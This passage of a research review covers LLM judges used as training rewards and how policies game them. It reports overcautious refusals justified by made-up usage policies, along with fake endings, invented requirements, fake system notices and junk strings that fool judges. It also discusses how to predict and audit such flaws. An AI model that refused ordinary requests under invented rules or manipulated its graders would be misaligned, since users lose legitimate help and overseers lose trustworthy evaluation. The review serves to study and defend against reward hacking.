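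On olympiad-style mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points in all nine combinations of judge model and training method. Judges trained on the newer models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers and lost at most 3.3 points on the older ones. Continuing to train three old judges on new answers cut their falls in accuracy from 5.5, 3.2 and 1.6 points to 2.9, 0.8 and 0.4.

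Harder questions may explain some of the original fall in accuracy. Singh and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, and these tend to be harder questions when the model is stronger. The gain from retraining is better evidence that old judges become outdated, since the old and new judges were evaluated on the same test. Unfamiliar questions were often a bigger problem than unfamiliar models. Accuracy was up to 10.2 points lower on new questions than on new answers to questions from the judge's training.

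These losses are modest because nobody had trained the newer models to satisfy the judge. In Wang's mathematics experiment, where the policy trained against its judge, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted more than doubled in a single run. The two studies measure different things, but they suggest that a judge can go out of date much faster during training than through ordinary model releases.

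### Judge errors and human disagreement

A judge that disagrees with a human label isn't always wrong. Wan and colleagues found several causes for the mismatches in their own data. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama-3's answers that the annotator had labelled harmless, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. It was plainly wrong about the refusals, because it processes the answer without the request and flagged them for containing dangerous words.

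Of OpenAI Moderation's 35 misses, 23 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. It has no category for misinformation, so it was applying a narrower definition of harm than the annotator. The cutoff on a rating scale can affect agreement as much as the definition does. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, its kappa with the human labels was 0.65 if scores of 3 or more counted as harmful and 0.31 if only a 5 did.

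Differences between judges can reverse a comparison between models. According to the HarmBench classifier, the attack succeeded more often against Llama-2 than against Llama-3 (4.4% versus 1.9%). According to OpenAI Moderation, it succeeded more often against Llama-3 (7.7% versus 3.5%). The human labels showed almost no difference between the two models.

Human labels also depend on how harm is defined. The annotator in that study counted answers about weapons or hacking as harmful if they gave steps, even steps that wouldn't work, but counted fake news as harmful only if it was believable. The labellers for Schwinn and colleagues could count any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the result was useless. Yang and colleagues give an example of an "unsafe" answer that faithfully translates a French sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures. Many people would rate that answer safe,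 and a judge that did so would violate the benchmark's policy but wouldn't necessarily be wrong about harm.

One annotator's labels can't reveal this kind of disagreement, so Wan and colleagues call theirs a reference point and not the truth. With several annotators, researchers can give them and the judge the same written rules, then sort the cases where the labels differ. If the annotators agree with one another but not with the judge, the judge is probably wrong, and better training or a better prompt may fix it. If the annotators disagree with one another, the developer has to decide what the rule should be before more labels or a better judge can help.

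## Reasoning judges in training: the Meta and Yale experiment

Reasoning judges, which work through an answer before scoring it, tend to do better on fixed tests than judges that score at once, and OpenAI used one for deliberative alignment. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu from the one behind Self-RedTeam) tested what happens when policies train against reasoning judges. The policies earned high scores even from a much larger model that had supplied none of their reward. But when the researchers read the answers of one of the best-scoring policies, they found it refusing harmless requests and inventing rules to justify the refusals.

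### How the experiment worked

As in the over-optimization study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a large model took the place of human opinion. This "gold" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which the team chose partly because it could read the model's reasoning. The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold judge gave scores from 0 to 9 to about 164,000 answers, which various other models had written to a wide range of user requests.
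2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well.
3. Three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) trained with GRPO against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.
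4. At intervals, the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 requests held back from training.

The reasoning judges also went through a round of reinforcement learning. If the gold judge's score was $s$ and the smaller judge predicted $\hat{s}$, the smaller judge's reward was

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

A prediction three points off still earned a reward of 0.89, while an invalid score earned −1. This round mostly trained the judges to finish in the right format, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%. Nearly all of their scoring ability therefore came from imitating the gold judge.

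Early trials had produced answers designed to manipulate the judge. The researchers therefore marked where each answer began and ended in the judges' instructions, and told the judges to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor.

### A rising gold score

Before training any policies, the researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 answers, using Krippendorff's alpha (multiplied here by 100). The 14B judge without reasoning scored 41.7 before it learned from the gold judge's scores and 87.8 afterwards. The 4B and 8B reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 89.3. Based on these scores, a developer would have little reason to use the extra compute that reasoning requires.

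The two kinds of judge had very different effects in training. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every policy was gaming its judge badly by the end. The researchers also tried penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths they tested with the 14B judge prevented the gaming.

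Wang's mathematics experiment, which also used judges that don't reason, shows a similar effect of judge size. Late in training, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge accepted 99% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, while the 3B version accepted 86% and the 7B version 47%. Size was a poor predictor of the acceptance rate across model families, though. An 8B Llama judge accepted 76% of the wrong answers and a 7B OLMo-2 judge accepted 89%.

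The policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also earned close to the maximum score from their own judge, but their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Among the reasoning judges, only the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced a falling gold score, and the fall was milder than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

A developer using the gold judge as a reference judge would have called the larger reasoning judges a success.

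### Refusals that fooled the gold judge

Liu and colleagues then read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The model refuses an ordinary request, such as one for an essay about good habits, by citing a usage policy that it makes up to fit the request. It also adds text that makes the answer seem to have ended, followed by what looks like an independent assessment praising the refusal.

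In the example the paper prints in full, the gold judge treated the made-up policy as real, detected no manipulation, judged the refusal correct and gave it a 9. Its instructions listed harmlessness as a consideration but contained no usage policy, so it had nothing to check the invented rule against. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times, eventually adding rules specifically for this pattern, but the gold judge still missed it.

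The policies probably discovered strategies like this one when the gold score suddenly rose. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, describes the result as reasoning judges moving the hacking to the gold judge.

The refusals also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the judge. On 250 creative-writing requests, the Llama policy, which has 8 billion parameters, beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 did so 85% of the time and OpenAI's o3 92%.

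On the benchmark's 500 harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics, the same policy scored only 39% against a different baseline, o3-mini. The judge's instructions may explain part of the difference. They require GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before comparing the other two on hard prompts, but not on creative writing prompts. Writing its own answer first could make an unnecessary refusal easier to spot.

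The two Qwen policies didn't do as well on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the starting models, so it isn't clear how often a policy would learn a strategy that transfers this well.

### Judges that compare two answers

The researchers repeated the experiment with 8B judges that choose the better of two answers. An answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its GRPO group that it beat. Comparing answers takes more compute than scoring them, because a group of eight answers has 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long. The reasoning judge picked the same answer as the gold judge 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning one.

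Again, only the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well with the gold judge, and it did so by manipulation. This time it answered the request instead of refusing, then restated the request with extra requirements that the user had never set and that its own answer met. It also added many false endings and repeatedly claimed that the answer was correct.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
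|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the comparing judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

These figures include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the policy trained with the comparing judge won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of those on hard prompts.

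GPT-4.1 was fooled even though it wrote its own answer first. In the published example, a user asks for a short program, and GPT-4.1 writes one that follows the planted requirements, then marks down o3-mini's answer for ignoring them. GPT-4.1 could see both answers before it wrote its own, so its own answer wasn't independent.

### Reasoning or imitation

Unlike the non-reasoning judges, the successful ones wrote out an analysis, and they had learned to do so by copying the gold judge's analyses. To find out which difference mattered, Liu and colleagues trained several other versions of the judge. In the table, "own reasoning" means the judge learned only from the reward for matching the gold judge's scores and never saw the gold judge's reasoning.

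| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, own reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, own reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, copied reasoning, short | 79.9 | Low |
| 8B, copied reasoning, medium | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B, copied reasoning, long | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, copied reasoning, long | 89.3 | High |

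Reasoning alone wasn't enough to prevent gaming. The two 4B judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but only the one that had copied the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with high gold scores. Adding rubrics that the gold judge wrote for each request gave the 14B judge the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained against it still gamed it.

Longer reasoning helped. The 8B judges averaged about 43 tokens for short reasoning, 200 for medium and 982 for long. Length may not fully explain the improvement, because the short-reasoning judge was trained on 125,000 examples and the other two on about 165,000.

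The table also shows that agreement predicts little. All 738 test answers came from ordinary models. If none of them contained a made-up usage policy, a judge could be wrong about every answer that does contain one without lowering its agreement.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. By "effective" they mean that training a policy with the judge produces high gold scores, and the policy whose answers they read got those scores by fooling the gold judge. A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning more closely may also copy more of its weaknesses, so the same answers would fool both. A more hopeful explanation is that the copied reasoning made the judge harder to fool, leaving only the flaws it shared with the gold judge, a much larger model. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

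Wang's results fit either explanation. Wrong answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge were hardly more convincing than usual to a Llama judge. Those that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges were somewhat more convincing, although a few of them were correct answers that the scoring software had misread.

Nor do reasoning judges always come out ahead, as Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiment showed.

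### When two judges agree

The usual defence against judge gaming is to have a second judge check the policy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, measures gaming by the growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor hide this growth. That is true, but in the Meta and Yale experiment the gold judge's errors grew as the policy produced more of the answers that exploited them, and the two judges' scores rose together. A narrow gap therefore doesn't show that the policy has improved, though a widening gap is still a good warning sign.

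*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that two models that agree may both be right or both be wrong in the same way. It also tested probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict. Across pairs drawn from 15 open models, the probes' errors were at least as correlated as errors in the written verdicts, and harder to detect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors overlap more when the same company developed both models, and when the models are more accurate. OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the benchmark result is weaker evidence that the refusals would fool judges in general.

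Other experiments do show gaming that transfers between developers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3-4B model write answers to school mathematics problems, judge them without seeing the solutions and train on its own verdicts. Zhou made the model answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

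Zhou then showed the answers to judges from other families. The share of wrong answers accepted rose over training from 48% to 57% with a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% with Google's Gemma. Requiring all three families to accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44%. The 55% came from the mildest of three runs, which averaged 65%.

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with gpt-oss-120b as a training judge for medical and science rubrics, where the gaming they measured didn't grow. This may be because a refusal can't easily satisfy a criterion that requires a particular medical fact. But they didn't count an error if even one of their three reference judges made it too, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

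Mahmoud and colleagues also compared these reference judges with human graders and found that the judges agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another. The Meta and Yale researchers read 100 answers from late in training but collected no human ratings, so the slow early rise in the gold score could be real improvement or a milder form of gaming. Human ratings of answers from before and after the sudden rise could show which it was. A reference judge that the training judge hadn't learned to imitate would be a cheaper but weaker test.

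### Checking that a refusal was warranted

The refusal strategy matters for safety training because safety judges are supposed to reward some refusals, and model judges may already overrate them. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) studied about 50,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons when users decided, 31% when GPT-4o decided and 27% when Llama 3 70B did.

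Part of the difference is that users declared more ties (41% of comparisons, against 19% for GPT-4o). These refusals lost about equally often with users (51%) and with GPT-4o (50%). Users may also dislike a refusal that was justified, and Pasch takes no position on who was right. Still, after Pasch controlled for answer length and similar factors, GPT-4o was more lenient than users only towards ethical refusals. It penalised technical refusals, such as those citing a lack of current data, about as heavily as users did.

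A reward that favours refusals regardless of the request can teach a policy to refuse too much. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. Another also checked for keywords matching a reference answer, a crude test that still removed most of the benefit of refusing everything. With the smallest model, a separate judge classed 42.6% of answers as reward hacking under the first reward and 25.5% under the second. With the largest, the figures were 18.3% and 11.9%.

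A safety judge usually has no reference answer, but it can decide whether a refusal is warranted before reading the response. Zhou's experiment suggests that the order matters. The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own solution before using the policy's answer, but 71.9% when it was only instructed to work the problem out again and compare. GPT-4.1's copied program was a similar failure. For refusals, the safest version would be to classify the request in a separate step, where the judge can't see any rules or requirements that the policy has invented.

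OpenAI's rule-based rewards, Self-RedTeam and MAGIC already do something like this. TriPlay-RL is more exposed because it doesn't start with any harmless requests, where a needless refusal could lose points.

In safe-completions, the helpfulness judge reads a refusal's explanation with the request, so an invented rule could mislead it. A judge given the developer's actual content policy could check whether the rule exists, which gpt-oss-120b could not do.

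## Predicting which flaw in a judge a model will exploit

The Meta and Yale researchers found the made-up usage policies by reading answers after training. Developers want to know beforehand which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit, but they can't learn this by testing the judge alone. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small judge to compare answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on a fixed test, but after about 450 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy was winning rewards from it with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The policy never exploited the original judge, even though that judge had accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time in tests, compared with 10.6% for the fine-tuned judge.

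Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers the more specific explanation that training can teach a policy to exploit a flaw only if the policy produces the pattern that triggers it and the judge accepts that pattern.

### Exposure

A pattern's exposure is the average number of rewards it earns per training step at the start of training:

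$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the pattern's propensity (the share of the starting policy's answers that show it), and $a$ is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts answers that show it.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them contain one pattern and the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 accepted answers per step. If another pattern appears in 0.5% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is about 1.2. A test of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as the worse flaw, but the first is rewarded more than twice as often.

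Each reward makes a pattern more common in the model's outputs, so the pattern that earns rewards fastest at the start should become dominant first. If becoming dominant takes a roughly fixed number of rewards, a pattern with half as many chances to earn them should take twice as long.

### Planting flaws at known rates

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and 14 patterns, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. The patterns include a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", a fake system notice and a bare claim that the answer is correct. None contains mathematics, and every judge was given the right answer, but a 35-billion-parameter judge from 2026 still accepted "{" on 85% of problems.

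The policy produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the rates rotated across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at each rate.

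The researchers then measured both halves of exposure. They gave each judge every pattern as the answer to 471 problems and sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of training problems. They recorded the resulting scores before training.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each:

- 24 runs paired four judges with hard and easy problems.
- 9 runs used three further judges on hard problems, to see whether the findings carried over.
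- 3 control runs had no planted patterns.

The judge supplied the only reward. A separate program, hidden from the policy, checked whether answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong answers that showed it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations.

### What exposure predicted

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems. In all 12, it exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first.

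| Score | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern (of 12) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Wrong-acceptance rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

AUROC measures how well each score separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The figures cover the 24 runs with the first four judges. The wrong-acceptance rate does well partly because it rules out the many patterns that a judge never accepts, but it is much worse at separating exploited from unexploited patterns among the rest. Accuracy scored below 0.5, so treating less accurate judges as riskier did worse than guessing.

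The 12 runs are weaker evidence than they look, because they began from only three starting policies. Six further runs provide a cleaner test. Each had its own starting policy and just two planted patterns, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The table shows one run of each type:

| Judge | Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
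| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of expert analysis | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
| | Claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Exploited first, at step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Exploited from step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
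| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in all six runs. It also predicted the timing fairly well: every takeover came within the range of steps that Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance, though earlier than their central estimate. They trained only on pairs in which one pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times the other's, so these runs don't test pairs with closer exposures.

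The results also help explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the original judge accepted it on 13%. Huang and colleagues averaged over many similar strings, which hid much of this difference. On hard problems, Lyu and colleagues' policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one.

Fixing a single flaw may not help much. In four more runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule and predicted which pattern would take over next. Predictions based on exposure were right in three of the four runs, while those based on the wrong-acceptance rate were right in none. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had originally taken over, another did so only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

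### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts which pattern becomes dominant first, but another can replace it later. In the Qwen2.5-7B run shown above, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by the end. The dominant pattern also changed in two other two-pattern runs, although the patterns that took over had started with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46.

Once nearly every answer is a lone "{", which this judge accepts 69% of the time, the average reward in a GRPO group is about 0.69. A pattern the judge accepts 86% of the time then gets a higher average reward and spreads, provided the policy still produces it occasionally. In all six runs with a second takeover, the later pattern had the higher wrong-acceptance rate. Predicting where a long run might end up therefore requires considering the flaws with the highest wrong-acceptance rates as well as those with the highest exposure.

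### Why hard prompts matter

No pattern took over on easy problems, even with an exposure as high as 9.4. The way GRPO calculates advantages can explain much of this.

Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 to a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is $q$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. (Dividing by seven instead of eight makes it slightly larger than in the GRPO examples earlier.) The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

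$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives each accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. They accepted about 65% of answers to easy problems, for an advantage of about 0.7. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but even then an accepted answer to a hard problem would get about twice the advantage of one to an easy problem.

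A pattern also loses ground whenever the judge rejects it. Averaging over acceptances and rejections, its expected advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

With a wrong-acceptance rate of 60%, this is +1.0 on the hard problems and −0.1 on the easy ones. So even with the same judge and the same flaw, training would strongly reinforce the pattern on the hard problems and slightly discourage it on the easy ones.

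Multiplying this expression by propensity gives a score that takes difficulty into account. Its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure. The score also helps explain the one wrong prediction in the blocking test. The judge accepted 30% of answers with the predicted pattern and 26% of the starting policy's answers overall, so the policy had little to gain from producing the pattern.

The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. However, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) also suggests that difficulty matters. It analysed 325 training runs in which models could cheat on programming tests. Models began cheating earlier when training moved from easy to hard problems than under many other orderings. The researchers suggest that correct answers are rarer on hard problems and so compete less with cheating.

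Deng and colleagues also found that models that cheated more before training did not always reach widespread cheating sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also changed the timing. Lyu and colleagues held these settings fixed, so a developer can't assume their timing formula will work with other settings.

### Do better judges hold out longer?

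Exposure compares flaws within one judge. In an October 2026 mathematics experiment, Wang studied what makes one judge easier to game than another. The most important factor may be the gap in capability between judge and policy, or it may be the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Wang measured how deeply a policy fooled its judge as the share of initially rejected wrong answers that the judge would now accept. If a judge accepts 22% of wrong answers at first and 54% later, the depth is (0.54 − 0.22)/(1 − 0.22), or 0.41. Gaming began, by the main definition, when the depth reached 0.5 for a sustained period. Before most of the runs, Wang picked out two comparisons in which the gap and the judge's skill pointed in opposite directions:

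| Comparison | Policy size | Judge size | Judge-to-policy size ratio | Judge's AUROC | Typical step when gaming began | Depth late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | 3B | 6.3 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | 7B | 4.9 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3.1 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | 3B | 2.0 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, gaming started earlier in the first row, where the judge is further ahead of the policy. If the gap between judge and policy determined how soon gaming starts, gaming should have started no earlier there than in the second row.

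Across all 12 judge and policy pairs, judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69). Neither the gap nor the judge's skill correlated reliably with when gaming began, and 12 pairs were too few to show which mattered more.

Better judges were harder to game in Wang's study, but Huang and colleagues' more accurate judge was easier to game. This may be because Wang used general-purpose models without fine-tuning them, while Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs for judging. Fine-tuning can raise a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers while making it more vulnerable to unusual ones.

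Wang's policies also fooled their judges in a way that is harder to audit. In one accepted answer, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Most of the accepted wrong answers that Wang examined had a faulty plan or an arithmetic slip inside a fluent solution. They share no string that a developer could search for, so their exposure would be difficult to measure.

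### What exposure leaves out

An average acceptance rate also doesn't show how a judge's errors are spread across prompts. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was always the same. The checker's overall error rate was the same in both kinds of run.

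Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. After training, this share was 2.5% when the accepted wrong answers all differed, but averaged 16% when they were the same. The 16% figure varied widely between runs, and the increase was much clearer with larger training steps. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when the checker rejects an answer on one problem, training makes that answer less likely on the others too. This doesn't happen to an answer that the checker accepts on every problem, and "{" is closer to that case.

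This may be why some naturally flawed rewards do little damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with standard programming tests that sometimes pass wrong programs. A check before training predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80), but the share of rewards that went to wrong programs didn't grow over 400 training steps. A wrong program that passes one task's tests is usually no use on another task.

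Exposure also doesn't predict how much harm a takeover does. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made a checker accept any arithmetic answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly sound working, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

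The largest gap in the evidence concerns flaws that nobody planted. Lyu and colleagues' control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps, but policies did find such flaws in Huang and colleagues' longer runs with a larger policy. *Checking the Checkers* describes another experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that took hold within about 170 steps. Nobody has tested whether measuring exposure in advance would have identified the flaws in those runs.

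### What a safety team would have to measure

All of these experiments used mathematics or code. To apply the method to a safety judge, a team would need to:

1. List the kinds of harmful answer that might get past the judge, such as those written as fiction or those that open with a refusal.
2. Sample the starting policy on its actual training requests and count how often it produces each kind. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, any pattern that took over would have appeared at least 30 times in 4,000 answers. One that never appears in 4,000 answers probably has a propensity below 0.075%.
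3. Measure how often the judge passes each kind. A program can confirm that "{" is a wrong answer, but people would have to confirm that a story contains usable instructions for a weapon.
4. Measure how often the judge passes the policy's answers overall, separately for each type of request.

The last measurement can change the prediction. Suppose 3% of a policy's answers are harmful but open with a warning, and the judge passes 30% of those. Another 0.8% are harmful answers written as fiction, and the judge passes 75% of those. With 256 answers per step, the judge passes an average of about 2.3 answers with warnings and 1.5 written as fiction, so answers with warnings rank first by exposure. But if the judge passes only 20% of all answers to these requests, the score that accounts for difficulty ranks fiction first. If the policy is already fairly safe and the judge passes 80% of all answers,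 both kinds pass less often than average, so training discourages them.

That calculation assumes every answer the judge passes earns the same reward. When the reward also depends on helpfulness, as in safe-completions, the team would have to compare average rewards instead of acceptance rates. It would also have to repeat the measurements during training, since a flaw too rare to matter at the start can later become the one the model exploits most.

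## Checking a safety judge before and during training: the Jev study

The exposure score covers only flaws that a team has thought to list. A team can also directly measure how often its judge confidently rates harmful answers as safe, and repeat the measurement as the policy changes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) did this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Policies produced fewer of the harmful answers that Jev confidently rated as safe when that probability set the reward. They produced more of them when the researchers converted the probability into a yes/no reward, even though they did better on a standard safety test.

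### A cheap judge with a stronger one behind it

TypeSafe AI launched Jev in September 2026. It is a "decision model", which chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. A user can send it a document with a yes/no question and get back a number between 0 and 1 (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). This makes it fast and cheap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured a typical response time of 0.15 seconds and a cost of about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with 1.89 seconds and $12 for GPT-6.

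If Jev gives a probability of harm $p$, its confidence is the probability of whichever verdict is likelier:

$$c = \max(p,\; 1-p)$$

A developer can accept Jev's verdict when $c$ reaches a chosen threshold and send the other answers to a stronger, more expensive backup judge. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,610 pairs of answers by picking the better answer in each, with GPT-6 as the backup judge. At their threshold, 31% of the pairs went to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

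The weakness is that the backup judge sees only the uncertain cases. With a threshold of 0.93, three harmful answers might fare like this:

| Probability of harm | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | Jev labels the answer harmful |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | The backup judge decides |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | The answer passes as safe |

The last answer is a confident miss. A better backup judge wouldn't help, because it never receives the answer. If the reward is $1-p$, this answer gets 0.97, almost as much as a perfectly safe one, so training could teach the policy to write more answers like it.

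Jev's confidence is also less informative when a wrong answer is well presented. Li and colleagues found that low confidence identified Jev's errors with an AUROC of 0.84 when both answers in a pair had the same style, but 0.76 when the wrong one was more elaborately written. Training can push a policy towards elaborate wrong answers, as it did in Su's experiment.

Lee and colleagues propose checking such a judge in four stages:

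1. Before training, fix the question and the confidence threshold.
2. Test the judge offline on answers that people have labelled.
3. During training, track its confident misses with two reference judges.
4. Have people audit answers from the end of training.

The Jev study set in advance only the rule for choosing the threshold. The other criteria, including the one that decides whether a training run passes, are recommendations based on the study's results, so nobody has tested them on new cases.

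### Fixing the question and the threshold

The main question for Jev is whether the answer contains content that "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society". In it, the researchers tell Jev to judge the content and ignore any claims in the answer about its own safety. Another question is whether the answer refuses the request, including by lecturing the user or answering a cleaned-up version of it. Decision models sometimes follow an option's name over its definition, so the researchers kept the normal meanings of "true" and "false".

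They set the threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of Jev's confident verdicts on 100 human-labelled answers were right. Jev therefore counts as confident that an answer is safe when $p$ is below 0.07.

In principle, Jev's probabilities could make this step unnecessary. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), describes them as calibrated, which would mean that about 70% of the answers Jev scores at 0.7 are harmful. Molas (2026) objects in *Jev can't be calibrated* that calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Jev returns the same number for the same input whoever sends it, so its probabilities can be calibrated for one company's data but not for another's. The objection is stronger in training, where the policy's answers keep changing, so a threshold that works at the start may not work by the end.

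Jev would miss some harmful answers even if it were perfectly calibrated. If it gave each of 1,000 answers a 3% chance of being harmful, and exactly 3% of them were, all 30 harmful answers would pass.

### Testing the judge offline

The main offline test used 1,609 answers from WildGuardTest, a public dataset. Human labellers had marked 267 of them as harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267, or 11.2%, and produced no confident false alarms.

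Jev gave confident verdicts on roughly 1,300 answers, and about 98% of those verdicts were right. That exceeds the 95% required of the threshold, yet more than one in ten harmful answers still passed the judge. A developer who cares about misses would do better to limit them directly.

Lee and colleagues ran the same test on two open safety classifiers, setting each to pass the same share of answers (19.4%) to a backup judge:

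| Judge | Confident misses (of 267) | Confident false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29 | 4 |
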